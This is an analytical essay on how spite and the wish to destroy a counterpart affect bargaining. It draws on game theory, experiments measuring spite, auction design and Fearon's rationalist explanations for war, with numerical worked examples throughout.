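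One-sided spite of any finite weight therefore raises the price of peace without ruling it out, but B may be unable to pay that price. Suppose B owns 40 sacks and values its life at 60 more, and the attack would take both. L is still 100, and at a weight of 1 A needs 45 sacks, which is more than B has. B can buy off A only if A's weight is below about 0.83.

The deal can also fail because, as in the original raid, A might take the payment and attack anyway. Benjamin studies one-time exchanges without contracts, in which one side acts and the other then responds. If the second mover cares only about itself, it gives nothing back, and the first mover, expecting this, doesn't trade. A spiteful second mover is even less likely to reciprocate. B could pay in instalments, each due after a season of peace, but these restrain A only while the remaining payments are worth more to it than an attack.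 B is unprotected after the final instalment, so tribute works better if nobody knows when it will end.

### Resenting the other's satisfaction

In these calculations A resented everything B stood to keep, including its life. If A begrudged only the grain, the second-to-last case would come out differently. Suppose A has a weight of 4. B would lose 40 sacks in an attack, which is worth 4 × 40 − 10 = 150 to A. Each sack B pays is worth 5 to A, so A will accept anything above 30 sacks. B has 40, so it can pay and live. If the same A resents B's satisfaction, it wants 78 sacks, which is more than B has, so B can't prevent the attack.

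When two agents resent each other's satisfaction, their utilities feed back on each other. A's pleasure in B's misery adds to A's satisfaction, which makes B more miserable, which pleases A again. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) studies agents whose utility depends on their own actions and on the utilities of others, so this feedback can arise.

In the linear case, A's utility is x minus s times B's utility, and B's is y minus r times A's. Substituting the second equation into the first gives A's utility as (x − sy)/(1 − rs). If rs is less than 1, this is A's utility in the simpler model multiplied by a positive constant, so A's preferences are the same in both models. Each round of resentment is smaller than the last, and the effect dies out. All the earlier conditions for a deal then apply, provided that x and y measure everything each agent cares about apart from the other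 agent.

If the product is above 1, the denominator is negative and the formula gives absurd answers. Ray and Vohra illustrate this with Hatfield and McCoy, who hate each other and love whiskey. Each man's utility is the whiskey he drinks, up to one unit, minus twice the other's utility. If Hatfield drinks one more unit, he should at first be 1 happier, which makes McCoy 2 unhappier, which makes Hatfield 4 happier still, and so on without limit. But the only solution to the equations makes Hatfield ⅓ worse off and McCoy ⅔ better off, so neither man chooses to drink, although both would be better off if both drank. The hateful society has the same weights but leads to the opposite conclusion, since its members would both be happier with nothing. When hatred is this strong, the conclusion depends on whether people resent each other's goods or each other's happiness, and it is doubtful that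 anyone resents another's happiness this much.

Ray and Vohra therefore concentrate on cases they call coherent, in which the equations have one solution and utilities don't grow without bound. This must remain true when some agents' utilities are held fixed, and each agent's utility must vary continuously with the others'. They prove that under these conditions every equilibrium is Pareto optimal, whether the agents love or hate each other. An equilibrium is a situation in which no agent can do better by changing only its own action.

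In one example, two agents with weights of one half each choose a number between 0 and 1, and each does best for itself at 0.5. Each is also pleased when the other chooses badly. They could agree to both choose badly, but each would lose more from its own bad choice than it gained from the other's. In equilibrium, both choose 0.5, and no agreement can improve on that for both.

So when people affect each other only through their feelings, coherent hatred gives them nothing to bargain over. The raid and the ditch are different because A's actions change how much grain B has. Ray and Vohra make the same point about the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. One can write that game in their form, but then either coherence or continuity fails.

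### When spite has no fixed rate

Real ill will may not be linear. In experiments, Beckman, Zheng and colleagues (2002) found that the effects of envy and malice depended strongly on people's relative positions. Brennan's envious person minds a rich neighbour's next sack more than a poor neighbour's. In a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which Heidhues and Riedel adapt, people dislike being behind others and, to a lesser degree, being ahead of them. Suppose A is behind and loses two units of utility for each sack by which B is ahead. One more sack for A is then worth three units to A, one for the sack itself and two for narrowing the gap, while one fewer for B is worth two. A's spite weight is therefore ⅔, and the weight stays below 1 however much A hates being behind. B is ahead and has no wish to see A lose, so the two would never agree to burn their grain.

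The result about one-sided spite holds for most shapes of the curve, not only a straight line. Suppose B pays A the amount L that it would lose in an attack. B ends up where the attack would have left it, so A's spite is equally satisfied, but A has L more sacks instead of c fewer. A therefore strictly prefers the payment, and should still prefer it if B pays slightly less than L, which makes B better off too. The argument requires only that A values grain, that small changes in the payment make small differences to A, and that A cares how much B loses, not how B loses it.

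The last assumption is the weakest. A chapter on envy at Econlib, an online library of economics, questions whether reducing the cause of envy reduces the envy. People have always enjoyed seeing the privileged brought down, but they may be responding to the change rather than to the smaller difference that remains. If so, A might enjoy B's payment on the day and want another soon afterwards.

A might instead enjoy only the losses it inflicts by force. B's payment would then be worth only p to A, so A would accept only a payment above sL − c. With the earlier figures, this is 90 sacks at a weight of 1 and 390 at a weight of 4. B will pay less than 100, so a deal is possible only if A's weight is below 1.1. This kind of spite can therefore rule out a deal even when only A hates B, however wealthy B is.

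A more radical objection is that some people may rank another's ruin above every material good. Kant writes, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on envy, that envy "aims, at least in terms of one's wishes, at destroying others' good fortune." A person can have that wish without being willing to give up everything for it. If A did rank B's loss first, A would give up its whole store for the slightest increase in the chance that B would lose one sack. No spite weight or utility function of Nash's kind could represent A's preferences, because no material prize, even a certain one, could make up for the smallest gain to B. Few people are likely to make such a large sacrifice for such a small chance.

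As with pure spite, a deal may still be possible if A begrudges only B's grain. Suppose an attack has an even chance of taking all of B's 100 sacks, and B dislikes risk enough to give up 55 sacks to avoid it. If A judges B's losses by their average, it prefers that B lose 55 sacks for certain rather than 50 on average, and A also gets the 55 sacks.

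## Spite in experiments, markets and auctions

How often spite prevents a deal depends on how many people feel it and how large their spite weights are. Economists have tried to measure both by giving people a chance to destroy someone else's money, sometimes at a cost to themselves. But people may also destroy money to reduce inequality, to retaliate, to pre-empt an attack or to end up with more than the other person, so an experiment measures spite only to the extent that it rules out these motives.

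### Objecting to other people's gains

Beckman and colleagues studied support for changes that would make some people materially better off and nobody worse off. Opposition varied widely between countries and reached 60% in some cases. It fell to 10% overall when people had to decide behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position they would occupy.

The 60% figure is a peak and includes envy as well as malice. The 10% figure is also hard to interpret, because anyone behind the veil might be the one who gains, so even a spiteful person has a selfish reason to support the change. Objecting was not irrational, since a change that costs nobody any money is still not a Pareto improvement if somebody resents it.

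### Paying to burn money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) charged players for destroying other players' money. They ran 29 sessions, mostly at Warwick University, with four anonymous players in each. The players first placed bets with money from the experimenters. Two of the four received more to bet with and then an extra gift, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet, and everyone knew this. After this stage, the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6. Each player could then "burn" the others' money, at a price that varied between sessions from 2p to 25p per pound burned.

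In the 1998 sessions, 62.5% of players burned something, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25p to stop most of the burning. People did burn less at that price, but they were about as likely to burn something, and on average they spent nearly 15% of their own earnings on it. Confusion explains little of the burning, since 58% of the players who understood the game and had also heard the rules explained aloud burned something.

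Much of the burning was probably not spite. Most burners took at least as much from richer players as from poorer ones, and the disadvantaged players targeted unearned gifts in particular, which suggests envy or a sense of unfairness. The favoured players burned other players' money because they expected the others to burn theirs.

In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo reduced the fear of being burned by putting only one randomly chosen player's decision into effect, so a player whose decision counted had nothing to fear from the others. Almost half the players still burned, and they destroyed about 23% of the others' earnings. The fear of being burned seems to account for some of the destruction at Warwick, but three-quarters of the players in the new experiment still treated the rich at least as harshly as the poor, so the results don't separate envy from spite.

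### Removing the ordinary reasons

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) describe the joy-of-destruction game, which they designed to remove such motives. Two players each receive some money and simultaneously decide how much of the other's money to destroy. Destruction brings no material gain, punishes no wrongdoing and reduces no inequality, they explain in a passage quoted by Improbable Research (2016).

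The players repeated the game. In one version, chance also destroyed some of the money, so a player who destroyed money could go undetected. Players in this version destroyed money in almost 40% of their decisions. When destruction could be detected, it soon died out, which Abbink and Sadrieh attribute to fear of retaliation.

The game rules out envy better than Zizzo and Oswald's, but because it is repeated, a player who has lost money may blame the other and retaliate. Players may also care about rank, since destroying an equal's money makes a player the richer of the two.

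*The moral costs of nastiness* (2009) reports a version that people played only once, with equal endowments and a cost for destroying. This rules out revenge, though a player who expects to be harmed might still retaliate in advance. Significantly more players destroyed money when chance might have destroyed it anyway, although this gave them no strategic reason to. Apparently some people want to do harm but hold back until they have an excuse, in which case their open behaviour understates their spite.

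Destruction in a game can also reflect anger at someone who isn't playing. In *Procedural Unfair Wage Differentials and Their Effects on Unethical Behavior*, Grosch and Rau (2020) had people do real work and then play a joy-of-destruction game. In one treatment, half the workers, picked at random, competed for pay while the rest got nothing. The unpaid workers then destroyed significantly more than workers in treatments without this discrimination, even though their victims were innocent co-workers.

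### Punishing people who behave well

Fehr, Hoff and Kshetramade (2008), in *Spite and Development*, recruited 621 men from villages in Uttar Pradesh, one of the least developed regions of India, for a trust game with a bystander. Players A and B each start with 50 rupees, roughly a day's unskilled wage, and the bystander, C, starts with 100. If A gives his money to B, the experimenters triple it, so B holds 200 rupees. B can keep all of it or give half back to A. C can then pay to punish B, who loses ten rupees for every two that C spends. Before learning what B did, C has to say how much he would spend in either case.

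If B shares, all three men have 100 rupees and B has done nothing wrong. Yet between 61% and 73% of the 205 men in C's role punished him, depending on the castes of the players. On average, they punished B more heavily if he kept everything, but punishing him either way weakens his reason to share.

This design excludes several of the usual motives. C is not behind B, has not been wronged and need not fear revenge, since the game ends there and the players come from different villages and never learn the name of each other's village. The design does not separate spite from a taste for rank. Fehr and colleagues define spite as the wish to lower someone's payoff in order to raise one's own relative payoff. The men gave explanations of both kinds. "To reduce B compared to me" is about rank, while "Imposing a loss in the game gives enjoyment" is closer to spite as a wish for the loss itself.

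Fehr and colleagues also report simpler games in which one man decided how much money he and another man of similar caste status would get. Nobody, including the experimenter, could find out what any individual had chosen. In one game, the chooser got 90 rupees whatever he did, and decided whether the other man got 90 or 70. Among high-caste men, 42% chose 70, compared with 21% of low-caste men. In another game, the chooser could give both men 160 rupees, or take 150 for himself and leave the other man with 100. About a third of each group gave up ten rupees to be 50 ahead. Envy can't explain that choice, because the other man would have had no more than the chooser under either option, but a desire for higher rank can.

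Most choosers were not like this. On average across all seven games, men in both groups put a positive value on the other man's money when they were ahead. High-caste men put a negative value on it only when they were behind, which is envy.

A stag hunt game showed how such motives can spoil cooperation. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. They get 10 rupees each if both cooperate and 7 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, he gets 3 and the other gets 7. By the fifth round, 67% of low-caste pairs were cooperating, compared with 19% of high-caste pairs and 40% of mixed pairs.

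Even a moderate spite weight can make a large difference in this game. A selfish player should cooperate if he thinks his partner is more than 57% likely to do so. With a spite weight of 0.25, the threshold rises to 76%, because cooperating risks leaving him behind and because his partner's 10 rupees now bother him. Above a weight of 3/7, he prefers not to cooperate even if he is certain that his partner will. The results don't prove that the high-caste men had such weights, since envy or low expectations of their partners would also make them wary. Fehr and colleagues doubt that low expectations explain the gap, because it persisted after the players had had time to learn what their partners would do.

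### Why a large market can hide spite

In all these experiments, one person can change how much money another gets, but people usually can't do this in a large market. Suppose A hates B, and both trade in a market with thousands of others. A's trades are too small to change prices, so they don't affect B's satisfaction. If A's utility is its own satisfaction minus s times B's, A does best by buying whatever satisfies it most, whether s is 0, ½ or 50.

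Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009) work out how far this argument extends in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, which merges Heidhues and Riedel's paper with two others, including Joel Sobel's *Do Markets Make People Selfish?* They prove, under some technical assumptions, that a price-taker buys as if selfish exactly when its preferences are separable, meaning that its ranking of its own possible purchases doesn't depend on what other people have or could afford. Linear spite meets this condition, but wanting a bigger barn only because B has just built one does not.

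If everyone's preferences are separable and everyone wants more for themselves, market prices and trades are the same as they would be if all the traders were selfish. An observer therefore can't tell from market behaviour whether the traders hate each other. If A refuses to buy B's grain, somebody else will buy it at the same price, and B loses nothing. When A and B were deciding whether to dig a ditch together, B's gain depended on A's consent, so A could hurt B by refusing. Spite gives A a reason to turn down a profitable trade only if refusing would hurt B.

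The result also assumes that firms maximize profits, which spite can prevent. Dufwenberg and colleagues imagine a firm in which one person owns almost half the shares and many small shareholders own the rest. The profits matter a great deal to him but hardly at all to the others, who might vote to run the firm less profitably if they envy him.

### When there are only a few traders

In a market with four traders instead of thousands, spite can stop trade altogether. *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (Lombardi and Tonin, 2018) gives an example, restated here with grain and cloth. Two farmers have four units of grain each, and two weavers have four units of cloth each. Each trader chooses how much of their good to offer. The price of grain is the total cloth offered divided by the total grain offered, and each trader receives a share of the other good in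 proportion to their offer.

A farmer values a unit of grain at two-thirds of a unit of cloth. A weaver values x units of grain at the square root of x units of cloth, so a very small amount of grain is worth far more to a weaver than the same amount of cloth. Each farmer also has a spite weight of one half towards each weaver, while the weavers care only about themselves. Lombardi and Tonin find that in the only equilibrium, nobody offers anything.

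Without spite, each farmer would sell about 0.035 units of grain for 0.047 of cloth. Measured in cloth, each farmer would gain about 0.02 and each weaver about 0.14. A spiteful farmer counts half of the two weavers' combined gain as a loss. That loss is 0.14, more than the farmer's own gain of 0.02.

Yet all four would welcome a different deal, so the bargaining range is not empty. Suppose each farmer sold a quarter of a unit of grain for 0.4 units of cloth. Each weaver would gain 0.1, and each farmer would gain 0.23, or 0.13 after subtracting 0.1 for the weavers' gains. The four could reach this deal by signing a contract, but they can't reach it under the trading rule, because each weaver would do better by offering less cloth.

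Lombardi and Tonin describe the gains from trade in their examples as high, but they mean the value of the first small amount traded, and the total gains here are modest. Altruism can also make trade collapse, as in another of their examples, where one seller cares about the welfare of a fellow seller, whose price falls whenever the first seller offers more. They also point out that with a continuum of traders, each too small to affect the price, the outcome is again that of a competitive market. Whether trade recovers gradually as the number of traders grows is an open question.

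### Bidding to raise a rival's price

When a few rivals compete in an auction, the rules can let one bidder determine the price another pays. In August 2020, Israel's Ministry of Communications announced the results of an auction of 5G radio spectrum. The Cellcom group had to pay 30% more than the Pelephone group for an inferior set of frequencies. Cellcom's chief executive tweeted, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us." Cellcom went to court, claiming that the auction's design allowed spiteful bidding, and lost.

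Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, start from this case and ask which ways of selling a single item withstand such behaviour. Earlier models put a weight on spite and found that it leads to more aggressive bids. Aradhye and colleagues object that shareholders will not usually accept a loss just to inflict a larger one on a competitor. Their model instead treats spite as a tie-breaker. A bidder first maximizes its own payoff, and harms others only if doing so does not reduce that payoff.

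Spite this weak hardly affects a deal between two agents, because any real gain for A outweighs it. But it is enough to spoil a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Selfish bidders have no reason to misstate their values, because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Suppose a field is worth 60 to A and 100 to B, and both bid what it is worth to them. B wins, pays 60 and gains 40. If A bids 99 instead, B still wins but gains only 1, and A loses nothing.

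A has to know roughly what B will bid, or it might win the field at a price above 60. Aradhye and colleagues set a strict standard, requiring that no bidder could harm others at no cost to itself even if it knew all the other bids. Some real auctions come close to allowing such harm. In a combinatorial clock auction, which sells many items in packages, a bidder can sometimes secure its own package and then place extra bids whose only effect is to raise what others pay.

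The only rules that meet their standard, and under which truthful bidders never lose money, are those they call threshold mechanisms. The seller approaches the bidders in a fixed order and offers each the item at a price set in advance. The first to accept gets it. For example, the seller might offer the field to A for 50 and then, if A refuses, to B for 70. A can keep B from getting the field by buying it, but if A values it at less than 50, A loses the difference. A can't change B's price. The main idea of the result is that if the winner's price depended on a loser's bid, the loser could use that bid to harm the winner.

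Such a rule has to put one bidder first, so it can't be symmetric. Under a symmetric rule, swapping the bidders' names would swap their results. Aradhye and colleagues prove that the only symmetric rule that meets their standard is never to sell.

They get the same answer if the rule must be efficient, which they define as never letting a bidder win when another has bid more. In the example, if the field is worth 60 to A and 100 to B, A accepts the offer of 50 and B never gets a chance to buy. The same can happen with any fixed price at which a bidder can buy, because another bidder may value the item more. Never selling meets this definition only because nobody wins, although by ordinary standards it wastes the item.

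These impossibility results are less damaging than they sound. They don't cover lotteries, so a seller could at least give everyone the same chance of being first by drawing the order at random. The losses from using a threshold mechanism can also be small. Suppose two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. By Aradhye and colleagues' formula, the best prices are 0.625 for the first bidder and 0.5 for the second, and the seller earns 0.39 on average. A second-price auction with no minimum price would bring in 0.33 if both bid truthfully. The buyers do worse under the threshold mechanism, since the item goes unsold 31% of the time. With many similar bidders, the loss of efficiency almost disappears.

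There is also some laboratory evidence that bidders do this. Aradhye and colleagues cite experiments in which people who thought their opponents valued the item much more than they themselves did tended to bid too high, which reduced the opponents' expected payoffs.

It is less clear that the telephone companies were spiteful. In the Israeli case, the accusation comes from a bidder that paid more than its rivals. Similarly, in Switzerland in 2012, Sunrise paid 34% more than Swisscom for an inferior package. But the companies also compete for customers, and a rival that has overpaid for spectrum may have less to spend on its network. A company that raises a rival's bill for this reason is harming the rival to gain an advantage, not out of spite.

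### How strong the measured spite is

If someone gives up money only out of spite, to harm another person, the choice puts a lower limit on their spite weight. Someone who gives up 10 rupees to take 60 from another person must have a weight of at least one-sixth. The table applies this limit to the experiments and adds one by the psychologist Paul van Lange, which Fehr and colleagues summarize. He found that 12–13% of more than 2,000 people in the Netherlands would sacrifice some of their own payoff to get further ahead.

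| Choice | Share who made it | Smallest spite weight that explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 25p to burn another player's pound (Warwick) | 62.5% over all prices | 0.25 |
| Pay 2 rupees to take 10 from a man who shared (Uttar Pradesh) | 61–73% | 0.2 |
| Give up 10 rupees to take 60 from another man (Uttar Pradesh) | 30–33% | 0.17 |
| Give up 60 units to take 200 (Netherlands) | 12–13% | 0.3 |

There is less evidence on the upper limit of spite weights. Fehr and colleagues describe a public goods experiment in which people could contribute to a common pot. About 13% of players contributed nothing and then punished those who had contributed. They did so only when punishment cost them less than it cost the victim, and the practice disappeared when each dollar spent took just one dollar from the victim, so none of those players seems to have had a spite weight above 1.

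A price of one for one also separates spite from a desire to be ahead. Suppose A values each unit of its lead over B at k times a unit of its own money. Paying p to destroy one unit of B's money widens the lead by 1 − p, so A will pay only if p is less than k/(1 + k), which is below 1 however large k is. If people paid more than a dollar to destroy a dollar, with retaliation ruled out, they would have to want the other person's loss for its own sake. None of the prices in the table is high enough to test this.

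Taken at face value, these weights would rarely prevent a deal. Two people with weights of 0.3 could share the harvest from their ditch in any way that gave each of them more than 23%. In the earlier example of an attack in which B would lose 100 sacks and A would lose 10, an A with this weight would accept about 15 sacks not to attack. Moderate spite of this kind is fairly common, at least when harming someone costs little, but how common depends heavily on the setting and on which other motives the experiment's design allows to affect choices.

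Zizzo and Oswald accept that people might respond more to the price if more money were involved. But they note that raising the stakes has made little difference in ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

A more serious limitation is that the victims in these games were mostly anonymous strangers, who could lose only money an experimenter had just given them. One of the men in Uttar Pradesh explained his choice by saying, "I wanted to destroy B", but the game let him destroy only B's rupees. Such a game also might not detect a man who wanted his neighbour dead, since he might leave the neighbour's money alone if burning ten rupees of it would not help him kill the neighbour.

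## When the aim is to eliminate the counterpart

Someone who wants a neighbour dead usually wants other things too, so one can ask how much of them he would give up for the death. In a war over territory, that amount can be measured in territory. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asks why wars recur although they are costly for both sides. If two states could foresee how a war would end, both would do better to agree on that result without fighting. Fearon shows that even when they can't foresee it, there is usually a settlement that both prefer to war.

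### War as a costly gamble

Suppose A and B dispute a territory that is worth 1 to each of them. If they reach no settlement, they fight, and A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, so war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A therefore prefers to war any settlement that gives it a share above p − cA, and B prefers any settlement that gives A less than p + cB. The bargaining range between these two shares has width cA + cB.

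In Fearon's example, two people can agree to split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with even odds of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

He assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither state likes gambling with its territory, and that they can divide the territory as finely as they please. He also assumes that war is costly on balance, and notes that this would be false if states enjoyed fighting "as a consumption good". If A wants B destroyed, it may dislike the fighting itself, but its pleasure in the result offsets the cost in the same way.

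Let h be what A expects to gain from B's destruction itself, beyond the territory. War is now worth p + h − cA to A. B's limit is still p + cB, so the two can settle only if p + h − cA ≤ p + cB, which simplifies to h ≤ cA + cB. The table uses p = 0.6, cA = 0.1 and cB = 0.2.

| What A expects to gain from B's destruction (h) | Least share A accepts | Largest share B concedes | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
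| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 only, with nothing gained by either |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | None |

In the last row, A would spare B in exchange for 95% of the territory, but B would rather fight than give up that much. Whether a settlement is possible depends on how strong A's hatred is relative to the damage the war would do, not on the value of the territory. If the war would do little damage, even a mild wish for B's destruction is enough to rule out a settlement.

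Because B is destroyed only if A wins, h also depends on A's strength. If B's destruction is worth H to A, then h is p times H. In the second row, for example, H is one third. When A's army grows stronger, B has to concede more because A is more likely both to win the territory and to destroy B.

Criminal gangs sometimes fight for such reasons. Next Big Idea Club's *Why We Fight* describes gang leaders in Chicago who don't want war, because gunfights are bad for drug sales. But a leader may be willing to fight anyway to avenge a brother or best friend. In the model, h is normally below the costs of a gang war, and a killing can push it above them.

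### What B can afford

A limit of 0.8 may seem too low when B's life is at stake, because B's cost of war includes the value it puts on its survival. If B values its life above everything it owns, cB is very large and B would give up the whole territory, but it can't give up more than that. The whole territory is worth 1, so A will accept it only if 1 is more than p + h − cA, which means h must be below 1 − p + cA. The next table keeps A's cost at 0.1 and assumes that B would give up anything to survive.

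| A's chance of winning | Limit on h | Limit on what B's destruction is worth to A (H) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8 | 2.67 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the last row, A will get the territory whether or not B hands it over, so B can offer A only relief from the cost of fighting. If that cost is also close to zero, any wish to destroy B is enough to make A fight, however much B wants to live. Unlike a spiteful A, an A that only wants B gone values a payment only for what it can do with the territory.

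B's best offer is therefore something that A can't take by force. If B has a skill that is worth 0.3 to A and would be lost if B died, the limit on h in the last row rises from 0.1 to 0.4. But the skill protects B only as long as A needs it.

### A life can't be divided

A and B can divide a territory, but they can't divide B's survival, because B is either alive or dead. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because states can usually link one dispute to another or compensate each other with money, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. He remarks that even in the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, the two candidates could in principle have taken turns, although this would have been unworkable in practice. B can also compensate A for letting it live, as long as A also wants territory and B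 has enough of it. The indivisibility of B's survival therefore matters only when B runs out of things to offer.

It matters more that killing is irreversible. Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. In many repeated games, players can keep the peace by cooperating until the other cheats and then retaliating. The gunslingers can't rely on this, because the first betrayal may kill the one who would have to retaliate. A tormentor is easier to restrain this way, since he needs his victim alive and will have to face him again.

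Irreversibility can also be a reason for A to wait. If A is unsure whether it will always want B dead, it loses only time by sparing B for now. This reason is weaker if B is becoming stronger or might escape.

An attacker that accepts territory in exchange for peace can also demand more later, and the new territory may strengthen its position. Suppose A has an H of one third and accepts 0.7 of the territory for peace. If the new land then raises A's chance of victory from 60% to 80%, h rises to 0.27 and A's minimum share rises to 0.97. At 90%, A would want more than the whole territory, so B could no longer offer enough to keep the peace. B may therefore prefer to fight at the start, while its own chances are better.

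Fearon thinks a fear of this kind contributed to the Winter War of 1939 between Finland and the Soviet Union. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press them for more. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to commit to making no further demands may have led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

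### Tossing a coin for it

When two parties can't divide a prize, they can toss a coin for it. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible, as long as fighting is costly. In his view, the real obstacle is that the parties can't bind themselves to an agreement.

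His argument applies even to B's life. In the case where h was 0.4, A and B could agree to a lottery in which A has a 60% chance of getting the territory and killing B, and B otherwise keeps everything. This gives both the same odds as war without the fighting. A saves 0.1, and B saves whatever part of its cost comes from fighting rather than dying. So a large h rules out every settlement in which B is sure to survive, but a lottery is still possible. Even if A cared only about killing B, they might agree to a lottery that gave A slightly better odds than war, if B thought avoiding the damage was worth the extra risk.

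But the loser of such a lottery would have no reason to submit. Clifton gives the example of two countries that draw lots for a holy site. The loser will fight anyway unless something binds it to the result. A loser who has to die is even less likely to comply, because no punishment for resisting could be much worse. A duel partly avoids the problem, since the same shot settles the dispute and carries out the result. Clifton suggests that advanced AI systems might bind themselves to a treaty by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry it out.

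*Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) shows that agents with incompatible goals can still cooperate before they toss a coin to decide whose goal is met. In its example, two robots rearrange blocks. One wants a block moved left, the other wants it moved right, and both want a pile of two other blocks reversed. Each gets a benefit of 12 if its whole goal is met and nothing otherwise. Doing all the work alone would take a robot effort worth 10, of which 8 is for the pile.

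If the robots toss a coin at the start, the winner does all the work and gains 2, so the toss is worth 1 to each. They do better if they first reverse the pile together, which takes 2 units of work each, and then toss for the last block, which takes the winner another 2. Each then has an even chance of gaining 10, net of the work on the last block. Subtracting the 2 units of joint work makes the arrangement worth 5 − 2 = 3 to each. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the figure as 4, but this omits the loser's share of the joint work, which their own formula counts. If the goals were worth only 8, neither robot would gain by acting alone, but the joint arrangement would still be worth 1 to each.

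Two enemies, A and B, could finish a flood wall that both need and fight afterwards, an arrangement Zlotkin and Rosenschein call a semi-cooperative deal. Each would have to trust the other not to attack during the work, and the work would have to leave each side's chances in the later fight roughly unchanged. B would prefer a wall that always needed repair, since A would have less reason to spare B once the work was done.

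The coin toss is less useful to B if B only wants to stay alive. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's model, nothing changes if negotiations fail, and they note that an agent whose goal is already met will therefore refuse any toss. B's goal is met as long as A leaves it alone, so B would consider a lottery over its own life only if it expected A to attack otherwise.

### Buying time

Although A and B can't divide B's life between them, they can negotiate how long A waits before attacking. Suppose A values an event a year from now at 90% of what it would be worth today. B's death in seven years is then worth slightly less than half as much to A as B's death now. A therefore loses only about half as much of this value by agreeing to a seven-year truce as by sparing B for good, so B may be able to offer A enough for a truce even if it can't offer enough for permanent peace.

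A truce with a fixed end gives B strong reason to flee, arm itself or strike first as the end approaches. A can foresee this and may attack earlier, which gives B a reason to act earlier still. Like tribute, the truce works better if neither side knows when it will end. It is also safer if B can use the time to make something that A will want to keep.

### Elimination for the sake of safety

So far, A has wanted B destroyed for its own sake, but A might instead want to be safe from B, as Genghis Khan did early in his career. Fearon analyses this motive as a problem of promises. In the following example, the territory yields a harvest worth 1 each year, and both sides value next year's harvest at 90% of this year's, so all the harvests together are worth 10. A war would cost each side 2, and the winner would keep the territory for ever.

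A has a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but B is growing stronger, and from next year A's chance will be 30%. War now is worth 7 − 2 = 5 to A and 3 − 2 = 1 to B. If they divided every harvest 60:40, A would get 6 and B would get 4, so both would prefer this to war.

But B will have no reason to keep to the division next year. A war at that point would be worth only 3 − 2 = 1 to A, so B could leave A with a tenth of each harvest and A would accept it. Even if B let A have all of this year's harvest, A would end up with only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A therefore attacks now, although it bears B no ill will and knows that B would rather avoid a war. A fears the peace it will have to accept once B is strong, and Fearon stresses that it need not fear an invasion.

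A guarantee would solve this problem. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by giving away part of its new strength, since this can save it from attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let others gain some too.

If A also wants B destroyed, war now is worth 5 + h to A. With a guarantee, B could promise A up to 9 of the 10, since B expects only 1 from war. They can therefore settle if h is less than 4, again the total cost of the war. A guarantee removes A's fear of the future but does not change h, so if h is 5, A attacks even a B that could never threaten it.

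This makes some guarantees dangerous to give. The simplest way for B to reassure a frightened A is to disarm, but disarming also makes B easy to kill, and even a small h can rule out a deal when the victim is weak. B therefore needs to know which motive A has before it disarms.

Powell points out that guarding against an enemy forever can also take more resources than fighting it once. Suppose B now holds the whole territory and has a 95% chance of winning a war. War is worth 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 to B. If B has to spend 0.2 of each harvest on guards to deter A, peace is worth 8 and B prefers it. If the guards take 0.3, peace is worth only 7 and B attacks. A's hatred can therefore give B a reason to eliminate A, even though B doesn't want A dead for its own sake. A might then want to promise peace, but B has no reason to believe it.

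### Deterring an enemy that wants to live

If A wants B dead, it may also want to survive, and B can use this to deter it. Suppose A values its own life four times as much as B's death, and could certainly kill B. If B or B's allies would kill A in return with a probability above one in four, A does better to leave B alone. If A put no value on its own survival, it would attack whatever the risk.

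In Fearon's model, retaliation raises A's cost of war. In the case where h was 0.4, A wanted at least 0.9 of the territory and B would concede at most 0.8. If B can raise A's cost from 0.1 to 0.3, A's minimum falls to 0.7 and the two can settle again. Deterrence can therefore make a deal possible when the most land B would concede is not enough for A.

Deterrence works only if the means of retaliation survive the attack. Fearon's two gunslingers both want to live, which would deter each from an open fight but not from shooting the other in the back. B therefore needs a way to retaliate even if A kills it without warning. A must also expect to be safe if it holds back, because if A thinks B will attack anyway, the threat of retaliation gives it no reason to wait.

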